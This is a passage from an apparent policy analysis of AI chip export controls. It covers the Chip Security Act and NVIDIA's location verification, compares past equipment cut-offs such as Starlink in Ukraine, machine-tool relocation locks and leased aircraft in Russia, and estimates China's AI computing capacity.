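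The remaining sales are better evidence. If Chinese regulators were convinced that NVIDIA hid controls in its products, they would have had reason to exclude the less advanced chips too. They tolerated $2.4 billion in quarterly sales, which suggests that they were at least weighing the security risk against what Chinese suppliers could provide. Private demand also persists. Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China. The buyers are evidently not much afraid of backdoors, although this is weak evidence of whether they would accept a chip that openly required a license from Washington.

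So the suspicion probably gave Chinese regulators a public reason for a change they already wanted, and may have made it happen sooner. NVIDIA came under suspicion for a feature it says it never built. A published license design would at least let foreign engineers see what the lock could do, but it would also confirm that Washington had the power the Cyberspace Administration was worried about.

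### What the Chip Security Act requires

The bill behind some of this suspicion is about finding chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify reliably whether they have been illegally diverted to a country of concern. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic on-site audits. Commerce would decide which kind to require. It would also have to make a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering.

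The committee's version gives the government more time than the original bill did.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Set up reports of diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
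| Require the stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Commerce must do so | Commerce may do so, within two years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, it might not require the first mechanisms until December 2027 or stronger ones until the end of 2030.

The toughest of the basic options is a location check, in which a server times the chip's reply to a message. If the round trip takes $t$ seconds and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip can be no farther away than

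$$d = \frac{vt}{2}$$

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within 0.8 milliseconds means the chip is within 80 kilometers, or 50 miles. Network delays make a chip look farther away than it is. CAIS Action Fund gives about 50 miles as the usual precision, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles at best. Even at 20 miles, the method could not reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, just across the strait in Malaysia.

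Verifying the location of chips does not disable them, whatever the result. An uncooperative state could refuse the audit and block the signal. The seller would then have to report that it could not confirm the chips' location, and BIS could hold up the customer's next order, but the chips already in the state's data center would keep running.

Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carried an August 2025 report that the bill "leaves the door open" to remote kill switches. The report may be referring to the later round of stronger mechanisms. However, CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that would make it hard for Commerce to require kill switches under the act, though manufacturers could still add them voluntarily. The quote comes from an earlier version of the bill, so the clause may not be in the final text.

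In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

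NVIDIA's conduct since then is better evidence than a remembered conversation. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips and that its records feed BIS audits. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking may be infeasible, though it does not prove that tracking would work against determined smugglers.

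In July 2026, lawmakers arranged to fold the bill into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make chips. According to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, China's embassy in Washington objected that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served nobody's interest. The embassy was responding to all three bills, so its statement doesn't show how much Beijing minds tracking. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported that in September NVIDIA and its competitor AMD were lobbying to remove or soften the chip provisions.

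By November, Congress had become more likely to act. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) attributed this to news that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the measures on December 3. Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final defense bill but was expected to do so within days.

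Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go beyond tracking by requiring licenses to operate advanced chips, with verification before a chip could connect. Depending on its wording, the law could create the power that NVIDIA and Castro object to and that the Chip Security Act leaves out.

### What supporters say in reply

CAIS Action Fund argues that location software has little in common with the Clipper Chip because the owner would control it, it could run on existing chips after an update, and it would not read anyone's data. Companies would hold the location records and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A disconnected data center could use on-site audits instead. Chip operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, and power use can reveal when a company is training a model, so an approximate location adds little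 to what they collect. These are good answers to NVIDIA's complaint about backdoors, but they defend a system that can't switch chips off, so they don't apply to an operating license, whose purpose is to stop the chip.

The argument about trade carries over better. CAIS Action Fund points out that if the United States can't tell where its chips go, it may have to refuse sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, giving those countries more reason to look for Chinese suppliers. Verification would allow sales that Washington would otherwise block. A supporter of licensing could likewise say that a customer Washington has doubts about must choose between a revocable chip and no American chip. That would persuade customers the government was about to refuse, but irritate those who can buy unlocked chips today.

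Supporters also distrust the industry's motives. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024, and it notes that chipmakers profit from every sale wherever the chip ends up. It also complains that trade associations want tracking proven at global scale before anyone deploys it, a standard no technology could meet. NVIDIA's financial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't affect whether losing a signing key would stop an ally's chips.

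Importing states may give more weight to how quickly the terms changed. In August 2025 NVIDIA defended software that customers choose to use "with the user's knowledge and consent." It introduced Fleet Intelligence as a voluntary tool that December, and less than a year later required foreign neoclouds to use it. The software still only reads data, but a buyer who watched an optional tool become compulsory might doubt a promise that the authority would not use a dormant license lock.

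### How to find out whether buyers would refuse

The November 30 requirement is an early test of how customers react to tracking. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that one American reseller with a business in Malaysia called the new export rules "another hurdle" but promised to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. This is only one company, and its business is selling these chips, so order records would be more informative.

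NVIDIA is applying the new American rules on remote access worldwide at about the same time, so a drop in foreign orders would not by itself show that customers disliked being tracked. Researchers could compare foreign neoclouds that NVIDIA compelled to adopt the tool with those that already used it, since the access rules apply to both. If $C$ is NVIDIA's share of the chips that the compelled companies order, $V$ is its share among the voluntary users, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the change, the estimated effect is

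$$(C_1 - C_0) - (V_1 - V_0)$$

If the compelled companies' share fell from 90% to 80% while the voluntary users' share fell from 90% to 88%, the requirement would account for about eight points of the ten-point drop, though companies that volunteered may differ in other ways. NVIDIA has not given a start date, so researchers still have time to collect the earlier figures.

Evidence about revocation itself would have to come from a choice between otherwise identical chips. A manufacturer could offer one version with a renewable license and one without, and vary the discount or the speed of export approval until buyers were equally willing to take either. The results should be reported separately for close allies and for governments on poor terms with Washington, because an average could hide a group that refused the licensed version on any terms. Real orders would be better evidence than a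 survey, because a government loses nothing by overstating its objections in a survey.

For China, an inspection would be the most useful test of whether suspicion of a backdoor hurt NVIDIA's sales. NVIDIA could let Chinese experts examine a chip's design and firmware, as far as American law allowed, and take apart finished samples. If regulators then admitted the chip, the suspicion had mattered. If the experts found nothing and regulators still told companies to buy Chinese chips, industrial policy would be the better explanation. If regulators also blocked comparable AMD chips without ever accusing AMD of hiding a backdoor, the accusation against NVIDIA probably made little difference to its sales.

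## What happened when equipment was disabled in wars and trade disputes

NVIDIA says the feature at issue in the H20 dispute never existed, so the dispute can't show what a state does when its equipment stops working. Other suppliers have cut off equipment that a hostile state was using. In the best-documented case, Russian forces in Ukraine lost access in February 2026 to Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Machine tools, leased aircraft and looted farm machines provide further evidence, though some of it is thin.

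### How Russian forces came to depend on Starlink

A Starlink terminal is a small antenna that connects to the internet through SpaceX's satellites, and it works only if SpaceX's network accepts it. SpaceX never officially supplied Russia. Grey-market traders got terminals to Russian troops anyway (Kitachayev, 2026, *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*). The Insider's *No connection* dates the first evidence of this to 2024 and reports that front people in third countries opened the accounts.

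Troops used the terminals to send drone video to command posts and correct artillery fire, and later mounted them on strike drones. Russia had earlier guided some drones with Ukrainian SIM cards, until Ukraine learned to detect and disable cards moving at high speed. In the fall of 2025, a specialized Russian drone unit called Rubikon began fitting Starlink antennas to cheap Molniya-2 drones, which could hunt targets 20 to 80 kilometers behind Ukrainian lines, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, found that Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian supply lines that winter, chiefly with drones that used Starlink or relayed signals to one another (ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*). Ukraine asked SpaceX to act after a drone reportedly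 guided through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region on January 27, 2026, killing six people.

### Registration and the date of the cut-off

By January 31, Starlink terminals in Ukraine were losing their connection if they moved too fast, though stationary terminals, such as those in trenches, were unaffected. Most accounts put the limit at about 90 kilometers an hour, while TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* cites a range of 75 to 90, just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones.

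On February 2, Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist that would cover those terminals too. It works like this:

1. Soldiers submit a terminal's identifying data through DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battlefield management system. Civilians and companies use a government portal called Diia or visit a public service center.
2. Ukrainian officials check the data and add the terminal to the list, which they updated once a day in the first week.
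3. SpaceX serves the terminals on the list and disconnects all others in Ukraine.
4. If officials find that somebody has registered terminals for Russia, they block every terminal that person registered.

The whitelist cut off the Russian terminals without anyone having to identify them, because unregistered terminals got no service. With a revocation list, Ukraine would have had to find them first. The whitelist also affected legitimate users. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by TWZ said that some of the army's own terminals had lost service because nobody had registered them yet. Offline licensing also denies use by default, so it too can cut off legitimate users who miss a step.

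Accounts of when the Russians lost service differ by four days. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 31, 2026* (2026) gives February 1, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Warsaw research center OSW, gives February 5. Traffic data point to February 4, when the internet company Cloudflare saw Starlink use in Ukraine drop sharply, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. AFP found at least nine bloggers close to the Russian army reporting the outage on February 5 (The Moscow Times' *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026)), and one Russian channel wrote that it had begun "yesterday evening." Most Russian terminals therefore probably stopped working on the evening of February 4. The February 1 date fits the speed limit better than the whitelist,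 which Fedorov had not yet announced.

### Measured effects and disputed claims

Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75% and then averaged 25% to 30% of its earlier level. Militarnyi, citing Cloudflare and the internet analyst Doug Madory, takes the lack of a recovery as a sign that Russia had not found a way around the block. This is the strongest evidence about the cut-off, because neither army produced the figures. The figures don't measure Russia's share of the lost traffic, since Ukrainians who hadn't registered also lost service. A partial Russian return could also be too small to show up in them. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 terminals that Ukrainians had registered for Russian use, which would be one in a thousand of the roughly 200,000 terminals in Ukraine.

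Claims about the fighting need more caution. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, as saying that Russian units had "lost all control" and had stopped their assaults in many places. A pro-Ukrainian partisan group claimed that friendly fire had killed a Russian assault group of 12, but TWZ could not verify this. Russia's deputy defense minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said that losing the terminals had not affected the drone forces at all. Pro-war Russian bloggers with contacts at the front contradicted him. They had little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success, although some Russian soldiers were using the crisis to ask for donations of equipment.

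Ukraine's figures do not show that the cut-off stopped the assaults. Its General Staff counted 338 clashes on February 1 and no more than 200 on any day from February 2 to 8, but the drop came two days before most Russian terminals stopped working. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the February 1 count was unusually high. DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, found that Russia attacked almost as often in February as in January, according to OSW's *Slowdown in Russia's advances on the front. Day 1469 of the war* (2026).

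DeepState also measured how much land Russia captured each month.

| Month | Land captured (km²) | Per day (km²) | Change in daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 445 | 14.4 | |
| January 2026 | 245 | 7.9 | −45% |
| February 2026 | 126 | 4.5 | −43% |

Russia's advance in February, the month of the cut-off, was the smallest since July 2024, but it had slowed at least as quickly the month before. OSW attributed February's slowdown to bad weather and Ukrainian counterattacks.

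AFP calculated from ISW's data that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometers in those counterattacks over five days in mid-February, its fastest gain since June 2023 (Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Made Fastest Battlefield Gain in 2.5 years Last Week*). The Insider cites a more conservative estimate of 49 square kilometers. ISW thought Ukraine was probably exploiting the loss of Starlink. However, OSW dates the Ukrainian operation to the beginning of February, and Ukraine had moved large forces into the area. The cut-off probably helped an attack that was coming anyway.

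The effect also varied along the front. A Ukrainian mortar commander near Huliaipole told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the Russians had "been slowed down for at least a month," while a soldier on the Vovchansk front saw no major change.

The evidence about long-range drones is more convincing. Rubikon had regularly posted videos of strikes 50 to 250 kilometers behind the front, but The Insider found none from the start of February. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniya drones attacking supplies in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. A drone far behind enemy lines cannot switch to a cable as a command post can. The speed limit may explain much of this, because it would have disconnected a fast drone even with a registered terminal.

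### What Russian troops used instead

Russian units never lost all communications. They still had radios, field telephones and fiber-optic cable, and could link positions with Wi-Fi bridges, pairs of antennas that pass a signal along a chain. These alternatives took more work to install and were easier to find. Ukrainian drones attacked the antennas and the soldiers putting them up.

By February 9, less than a week after the cut-off, Beskrestnov was reporting mass deliveries of terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites. Those satellites are geostationary, meaning that they stay above one point on the equator at a height of about 36,000 kilometers. A message and its reply must each go up and come down again. At the speed of light, 300,000 kilometers a second, that takes at least

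$$\frac{4 \times 36{,}000}{300{,}000} = 0.48$$

seconds. For Starlink's satellites, at about 550 kilometers, the same calculation gives seven thousandths of a second. Half a second is tolerable for a text message but awkward for steering a drone toward a moving truck. Troops had other complaints. The dish was large and conspicuous, wind could knock it out of alignment, and the advertised 100 megabits a second was in practice enough to send a message.

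For drones, Russia relied more on mesh networks, in which each aircraft relays signals for the others. Beskrestnov estimated that these networks let operators control drones up to 600 kilometers away. Russia therefore had a partial substitute for Starlink even in the air. However, Fedorov announced in late February that Ukraine had destroyed the relay equipment in Belarus that guided some of the drones.

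Russia also tried to get its terminals onto the whitelist. Its agents paid Ukrainians to register them, and Ukrainian officials accused Russia of blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering them. A Ukrainian hacker group offered fake registration services and collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees. Ukraine's Defense Ministry confirmed the operation. Kolomychenko (2026) reports in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* that Ruslan Leviev, founder of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, thought soldiers might be able to change a terminal's serial number.

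A false registration has limited value because SpaceX can still see where the terminal is. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak told Kitachayev that a terminal registered in Ukraine but operating on the Russian side of the front would be exposed by its location. An authority that licenses chips could not check location this way, because a license request carried out of a sealed building does not reveal where the chip is.

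### How long the effect has lasted

Forecasts made soon after the cut-off varied widely. In March, Stupak expected Russia to need about three months, possibly longer, to deploy a technical solution at scale. The Insider cited Ukrainian estimates that rebuilding the chains of command would take up to six months. Kolomychenko predicted in February that the loss would mean "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems," and this prediction has proved largely accurate.

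Russia's communications problems continued into spring. Russia lost a net 116 square kilometers in April, its first monthly loss since August 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026). ISW listed the loss of Starlink as one possible cause, alongside Ukrainian counteroffensives and the Kremlin's blocking of Telegram, a messaging app that Russian soldiers relied on. Mud also usually slows Russian advances in March and April. In May, Sedlák (2026), in *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia's communications problems*, gave communications failures a larger role. He noted that new Russian terminals were arriving in large quantities, but thought it might take years to match Starlink's service.

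The closest replacement is Rassvet, a Russian network of low-orbit satellites. Russia launched the first 16 on March 24 and another 16 on July 19. By the end of August, ISW counted 12 at about 550 kilometers, all from the first launch. They reportedly gave Russian forces up to an hour and a half of connection a day over Ukraine. Beskrestnov estimated that continuous service would require at least 200 to 300 working satellites.

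At 16 satellites per launch, Russia would need 13 launches to put 200 working Rassvet satellites in orbit if none failed, and 34 if only 12 of every 32 worked. ISW calculated from Russia's past use of the necessary rocket that it could manage about two launches a year. That estimate now looks slightly low, because Russia had put a third batch into orbit by December 4 (Vivdych (2026), *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*). Even at three launches a year, reaching 200 working satellites would take more than four years with no failures and more than eleven if only 12 of every 32 worked.

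In early November, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was already using the Rassvet satellite network for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). A week later it said that none of the 30 satellites had reached its planned orbit (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia's Starlink rival falls short*). Both claims can be true, because satellites below the intended operating height, which ISW gives as 870 kilometers, can still relay messages, although they won't stay up as long.

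On December 3, Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found Rassvet equipment in a Molniya strike drone, the type that had disappeared in February. If so, Russia took about ten months to put a low-orbit link back on that drone, and the link probably still works for only a small part of the day. The evidence comes from only one party to the war, so photographs of the equipment from an independent laboratory would help confirm it.

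How long the effect lasts therefore depends on the task. Russian commanders could exchange messages within days, but they have gone ten months without a full replacement for fast, mobile internet.

### The same controls turned on Ukraine

Eight months after SpaceX limited the speed of terminals at Ukraine's request, speed limits affected Ukrainian units using Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On October 14, 2026, drones began losing their connection above 160 kilometers an hour. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again the day after, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Sources told Western journalists that the Trump administration was behind the limits, which came during a dispute with President Volodymyr Zelensky.

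*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that on the first day of the restriction, the open-source project Oko Gora recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment than the previous month's daily average. One day's count can mislead, and Oko Gora counts only the hits it can find evidence of. Still, the effect of a sudden restriction is easier to separate from the effects of weather and troop movements in a daily count than in a monthly change in territory. A Ukrainian commander said that his unit alone lost more than $1 million worth of drones during the first night.

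SpaceX lifted the limits on October 24. On November 12, Zelensky said they were back, at 161 kilometers an hour (Al-Monitor's *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026)). On November 24, he said they were still in place (NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*). SpaceX denied this. "There has been no change," an official told Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*. Connection records could settle the matter, but neither party has released any so far.

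Ukraine is now looking for other suppliers. Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* that Starlink, which Ukraine had considered a vital advantage, has become a liability. Kuragina estimates that an independent Ukrainian network would take years to build and expects Ukraine to use a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones in the meantime. This supports the objection that a power to disable equipment also threatens friendly customers, since helping to design the controls on Russia's terminals did not protect Ukraine's own.

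### Farm machines from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol looted a John Deere dealership. CNN reported on May 1 that they had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters, and had hauled some of them more than 1,100 kilometers to Chechnya. The dealership tracked the machines through their GPS equipment. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

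Almost all of this comes from one Ukrainian businessman, whom CNN did not name. He also said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. No public follow-up has established whether they succeeded, so the case shows at most that the harvesters would not start for a few weeks.

The thieves probably had a good chance of unlocking the harvesters. The news site Motherboard reported in 2017 that American farmers were repairing their own tractors with cracked John Deere software that circulated in Eastern Europe. In August 2022, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed at the DEF CON hacking conference how to take full control of the computer behind a Deere tractor's touchscreen. The researcher had physical access to the hardware, as the thieves did. The demonstration did not involve unlocking a stolen harvester, though. The thieves could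 also have sold the machines for parts.

The lock also depended on a data connection, which the thieves apparently left working. A state that expected a remote shutdown would remove the antenna before moving the equipment.

### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Some machine tools don't need to receive a command. Japanese manufacturers such as DMG Mori and Yamazaki Mazak fit certain computer-controlled lathes and milling machines with relocation detectors. These are meant to stop a buyer with an export license from passing the machine on to an arms factory. Using one goes roughly as follows:

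1. The manufacturer or its dealer installs the machine at the approved site and activates it.
2. A sensor inside the machine registers if somebody moves it.
3. The machine then refuses to run.
4. The owner asks the manufacturer for permission to restart it. The manufacturer checks the new location and, if it approves, supplies a code or sends a technician.

Like offline licensing, the lock works without a network connection, even if the manufacturer never learns of the move.

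Russia would be a good test of relocation locks, since its arms industry uses many foreign machine tools and most of their makers left the country after the 2022 invasion. Investigators, including the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, have since documented Western and Japanese machines in Russian arms plants, so the locks clearly did not deprive Russia of these tools in general. But a machine at work in a Russian plant is weak evidence that somebody defeated its lock. The plant may have bought the machine before the war and never moved it, the model may lack a relocation detector, or a dealer in a third country may have supplied the unlock code.

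Nobody has published how many machines locked in Russia or how many of those Russian engineers returned to service. Without both numbers, it is impossible to tell whether the locks failed or were not triggered.

### ASML, TSMC and an invasion of Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that ASML had reassured Dutch officials it could do this remotely. The companies declined to comment.

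Nobody has used ASML's reported ability to remotely disable its machines at TSMC. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and the mechanism has not been made public, so it might be a software lock that engineers could eventually remove or a command that does lasting damage. An invader might also cut the factory's connections before ASML sent the command, and TSMC's staff would then have to disable the machines on site.

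The machines would not run for long anyway without regular servicing, spare parts and software updates from outside. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. An AI chip needs much less attention once it is installed, so even a successful shutdown in Taiwan would be weak evidence of how a chip behaves after its supplier stops supporting it.

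### Leased aircraft without a lock

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying more than 400 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, owned by foreign leasing companies. Sanctions required the owners to end the leases. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support, and Bermuda, where most of the aircraft were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness. The aircraft had no remote lock, so the owners could not stop the engines.

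Russia responded within days with a law that let its airlines register the planes at home and keep flying them. The airlines mostly avoided countries where an owner might seize a plane. Reuters reported in August 2022 that the airlines had begun stripping some planes for parts, and a year later it found from customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russia despite the sanctions. Passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but recovered to about 112 million in 2024.

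Those totals include planes that Russian airlines owned outright, and sanctions and closed airspace also reduced travel, so they don't isolate the effect of losing support. They do rule out a rapid collapse. The seizure itself is very well documented because the owners had to prove their losses to insurers, and in June 2025 the High Court in London ruled in their favor. AerCap, the largest of these owners, had lost 113 aircraft.

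AI chips already sold without a lock are in much the same position as these aircraft, and a state could probably keep them running by similar means.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the equipment needed from outside | Who cut it off | How the holder responded | How long the effect lasted | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, Russian forces | SpaceX's satellites and its acceptance of each terminal | SpaceX, using Ukraine's whitelist | Cables, radios, its own satellites, false registrations | Days for basic messages; ten months and counting for fast mobile internet | Independent data on traffic; disputed effects on the fighting |
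| Starshield, Ukrainian forces | The same | SpaceX, reportedly at the White House's direction | Slower flights and a search for new suppliers | Ten days in October; disputed since November | Open-source count of hits; SpaceX denies the November limits |
| Melitopol farm machines | A connection and a remote unlock | Unclear | Reportedly hired consultants to bypass the lock | At least a few weeks | Almost entirely one anonymous source |
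| Machine tools with relocation locks | A code from the manufacturer after any move | The lock triggers itself | Unknown | Unknown | Many sightings of foreign tools, no count of defeated locks |
| EUV machines in Taiwan | Servicing, parts and software | Nobody so far | None | Never used | Anonymous sources |
| Leased aircraft in Russia | Parts, manuals and certificates | Owners, manufacturers and regulators | Re-registered them, smuggled parts, dismantled some | No rapid stoppage; traffic recovered by 2024 | Court rulings, customs records and official statistics |

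Starlink is the best example of a cut-off that worked against a state. It worked because the terminals depend on SpaceX's satellites, which Axe numbers at more than 10,000. Russian engineers had thousands of terminals to take apart, but they could not replace the satellites by doing so. A chip in a state's own data center, by contrast, does the arithmetic itself, so a state that has defeated the lock needs nothing else to use the chip. Starlink is therefore more like rented computing, which the November remote-access rule tries to restrict, than like a licensed chip.

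A machine tool with a relocation lock is the closest match to a chip under offline licensing. The holder has the whole machine, the lock works offline, and only the manufacturer can supply the code needed to restart it. The main difference is that the machine tool needs a code only if somebody moves it, while the chip would keep needing new licenses even if it never moved. A Russian factory could therefore keep using a machine tool indefinitely by leaving it where it was.

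A chip would probably also be harder to unlock than a machine tool. Workshops often replace an old lathe's electronic controller with one from another company, which would remove any lock in the original controller and keep the valuable mechanical parts. The valuable part of an AI chip is the circuit, and Petrie's 2025 design would put thousands of locks inside it. On the other hand, a factory that badly needs a dozen lathes can have engineers work on them one at a time, and its successes would never become public. A state could also keep it secret if it unlocked chips.

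### The records that would show how long a cut-off lasts

To measure how long a lock holds, researchers need a list of machines that stopped and the date on which each one worked again. If $N$ machines stopped, $r$ are known to be working again and $u$ have disappeared from view, the share still disabled is between

$$\frac{N - r - u}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{N - r}{N}$$

For the Melitopol machines, $N$ is at most 27, $r$ is zero and $u$ equals $N$, so the share still disabled today could be anywhere from none to all. A list of 100 machines that lacked the current status of only five would give a much narrower range, even if the list came from one manufacturer.

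Machine-tool makers could best begin such a list because they know which machines they fitted with relocation detectors, where they installed those machines and which owners asked for a code after a move. They could give the serial numbers to investigators who identify machines in photographs and videos from Russian factories. If a machine appeared at work in a new building and its maker had never issued a second code, somebody had probably defeated the lock or kept the sensor from detecting the move. The date of the picture would set an upper limit on how long this took. Factories have no reason to film machines that won't start, so footage would overrepresent the cases where the lock failed. The list should therefore also include machines that investigators later find idle.

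John Deere could say whether any of the 27 machines has contacted its servers since 2022. SpaceX could publish monthly totals of connection attempts and accepted connections from the Russian side of the front, without identifying any Ukrainian unit. A rise in accepted connections would reveal successful false registrations too few to show up in Cloudflare's national figures.

None of these records would show how long it takes to free an AI chip, which only the destructive tests described earlier could measure. Unlike those tests, though, the machine tool records could show how long a state takes to free equipment when its own factories need it and its engineers are working without outside help.

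## How much AI capability a state keeps after losing its imported chips

Even a perfect lock would take away only the AI training and use that depend on locked chips. The training and use that a state could still carry out are its retained capability. This can come from imported chips without locks, domestic chips, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and models the state has already trained. Similarly, Russian troops kept fighting after they lost Starlink because they still had radios, cables and satellites of their own.

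Take an invented state with 100 units of computing power on revocable chips, 40 on domestic chips and 20 on older imports that have no lock. (A unit could be 10,000 H100s.) Once the authority stops issuing licenses and the last allowances run out, the state keeps

$$\frac{40 + 20}{100 + 40 + 20} = \frac{60}{160} = 37.5\%$$

of what it had. The result depends heavily on when the state bought its chips. An authority can revoke only chips made after manufacturers introduce a lock, so if the state had imported all its chips before then, it would keep everything.

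### What China has in 2026

China is the most important real case and one of the hardest to measure. Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the number an H100 can do. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

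| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total | Who could take it away now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | Nobody |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% | Nobody |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% | Nobody |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% | Foreign providers |

Nobody has disclosed a license lock on any of the chips inside China, so an authority could not stop those chips by withholding licenses. Foreign providers could close the rented accounts, and the November 2026 rule on remote access is aimed at some of them. If they all did, China would lose 36% of its computing power and keep about 1.8 million H100e.

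H100e is a crude unit because it measures only arithmetic. China bought about 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H20s, but these count as only 224,000 H100e because an H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of an H200. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. So China's older imports are more useful for running AI than the table suggests.

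The count excluded H200 orders, which were still awaiting approval. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so 100,000 of them would have increased legal imports by more than a fifth. By December NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, which makes large deliveries unlikely for now. Any that did arrive have no license lock, so they count among the chips China would keep.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's estimate for China of 2.8 million H100 equivalents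 would be 14% of a world total of 20 million, or 9% without rented chips, which is close to Epoch's 10%.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of China's domestic chip stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch assumed that more of the chips were recent, powerful models.

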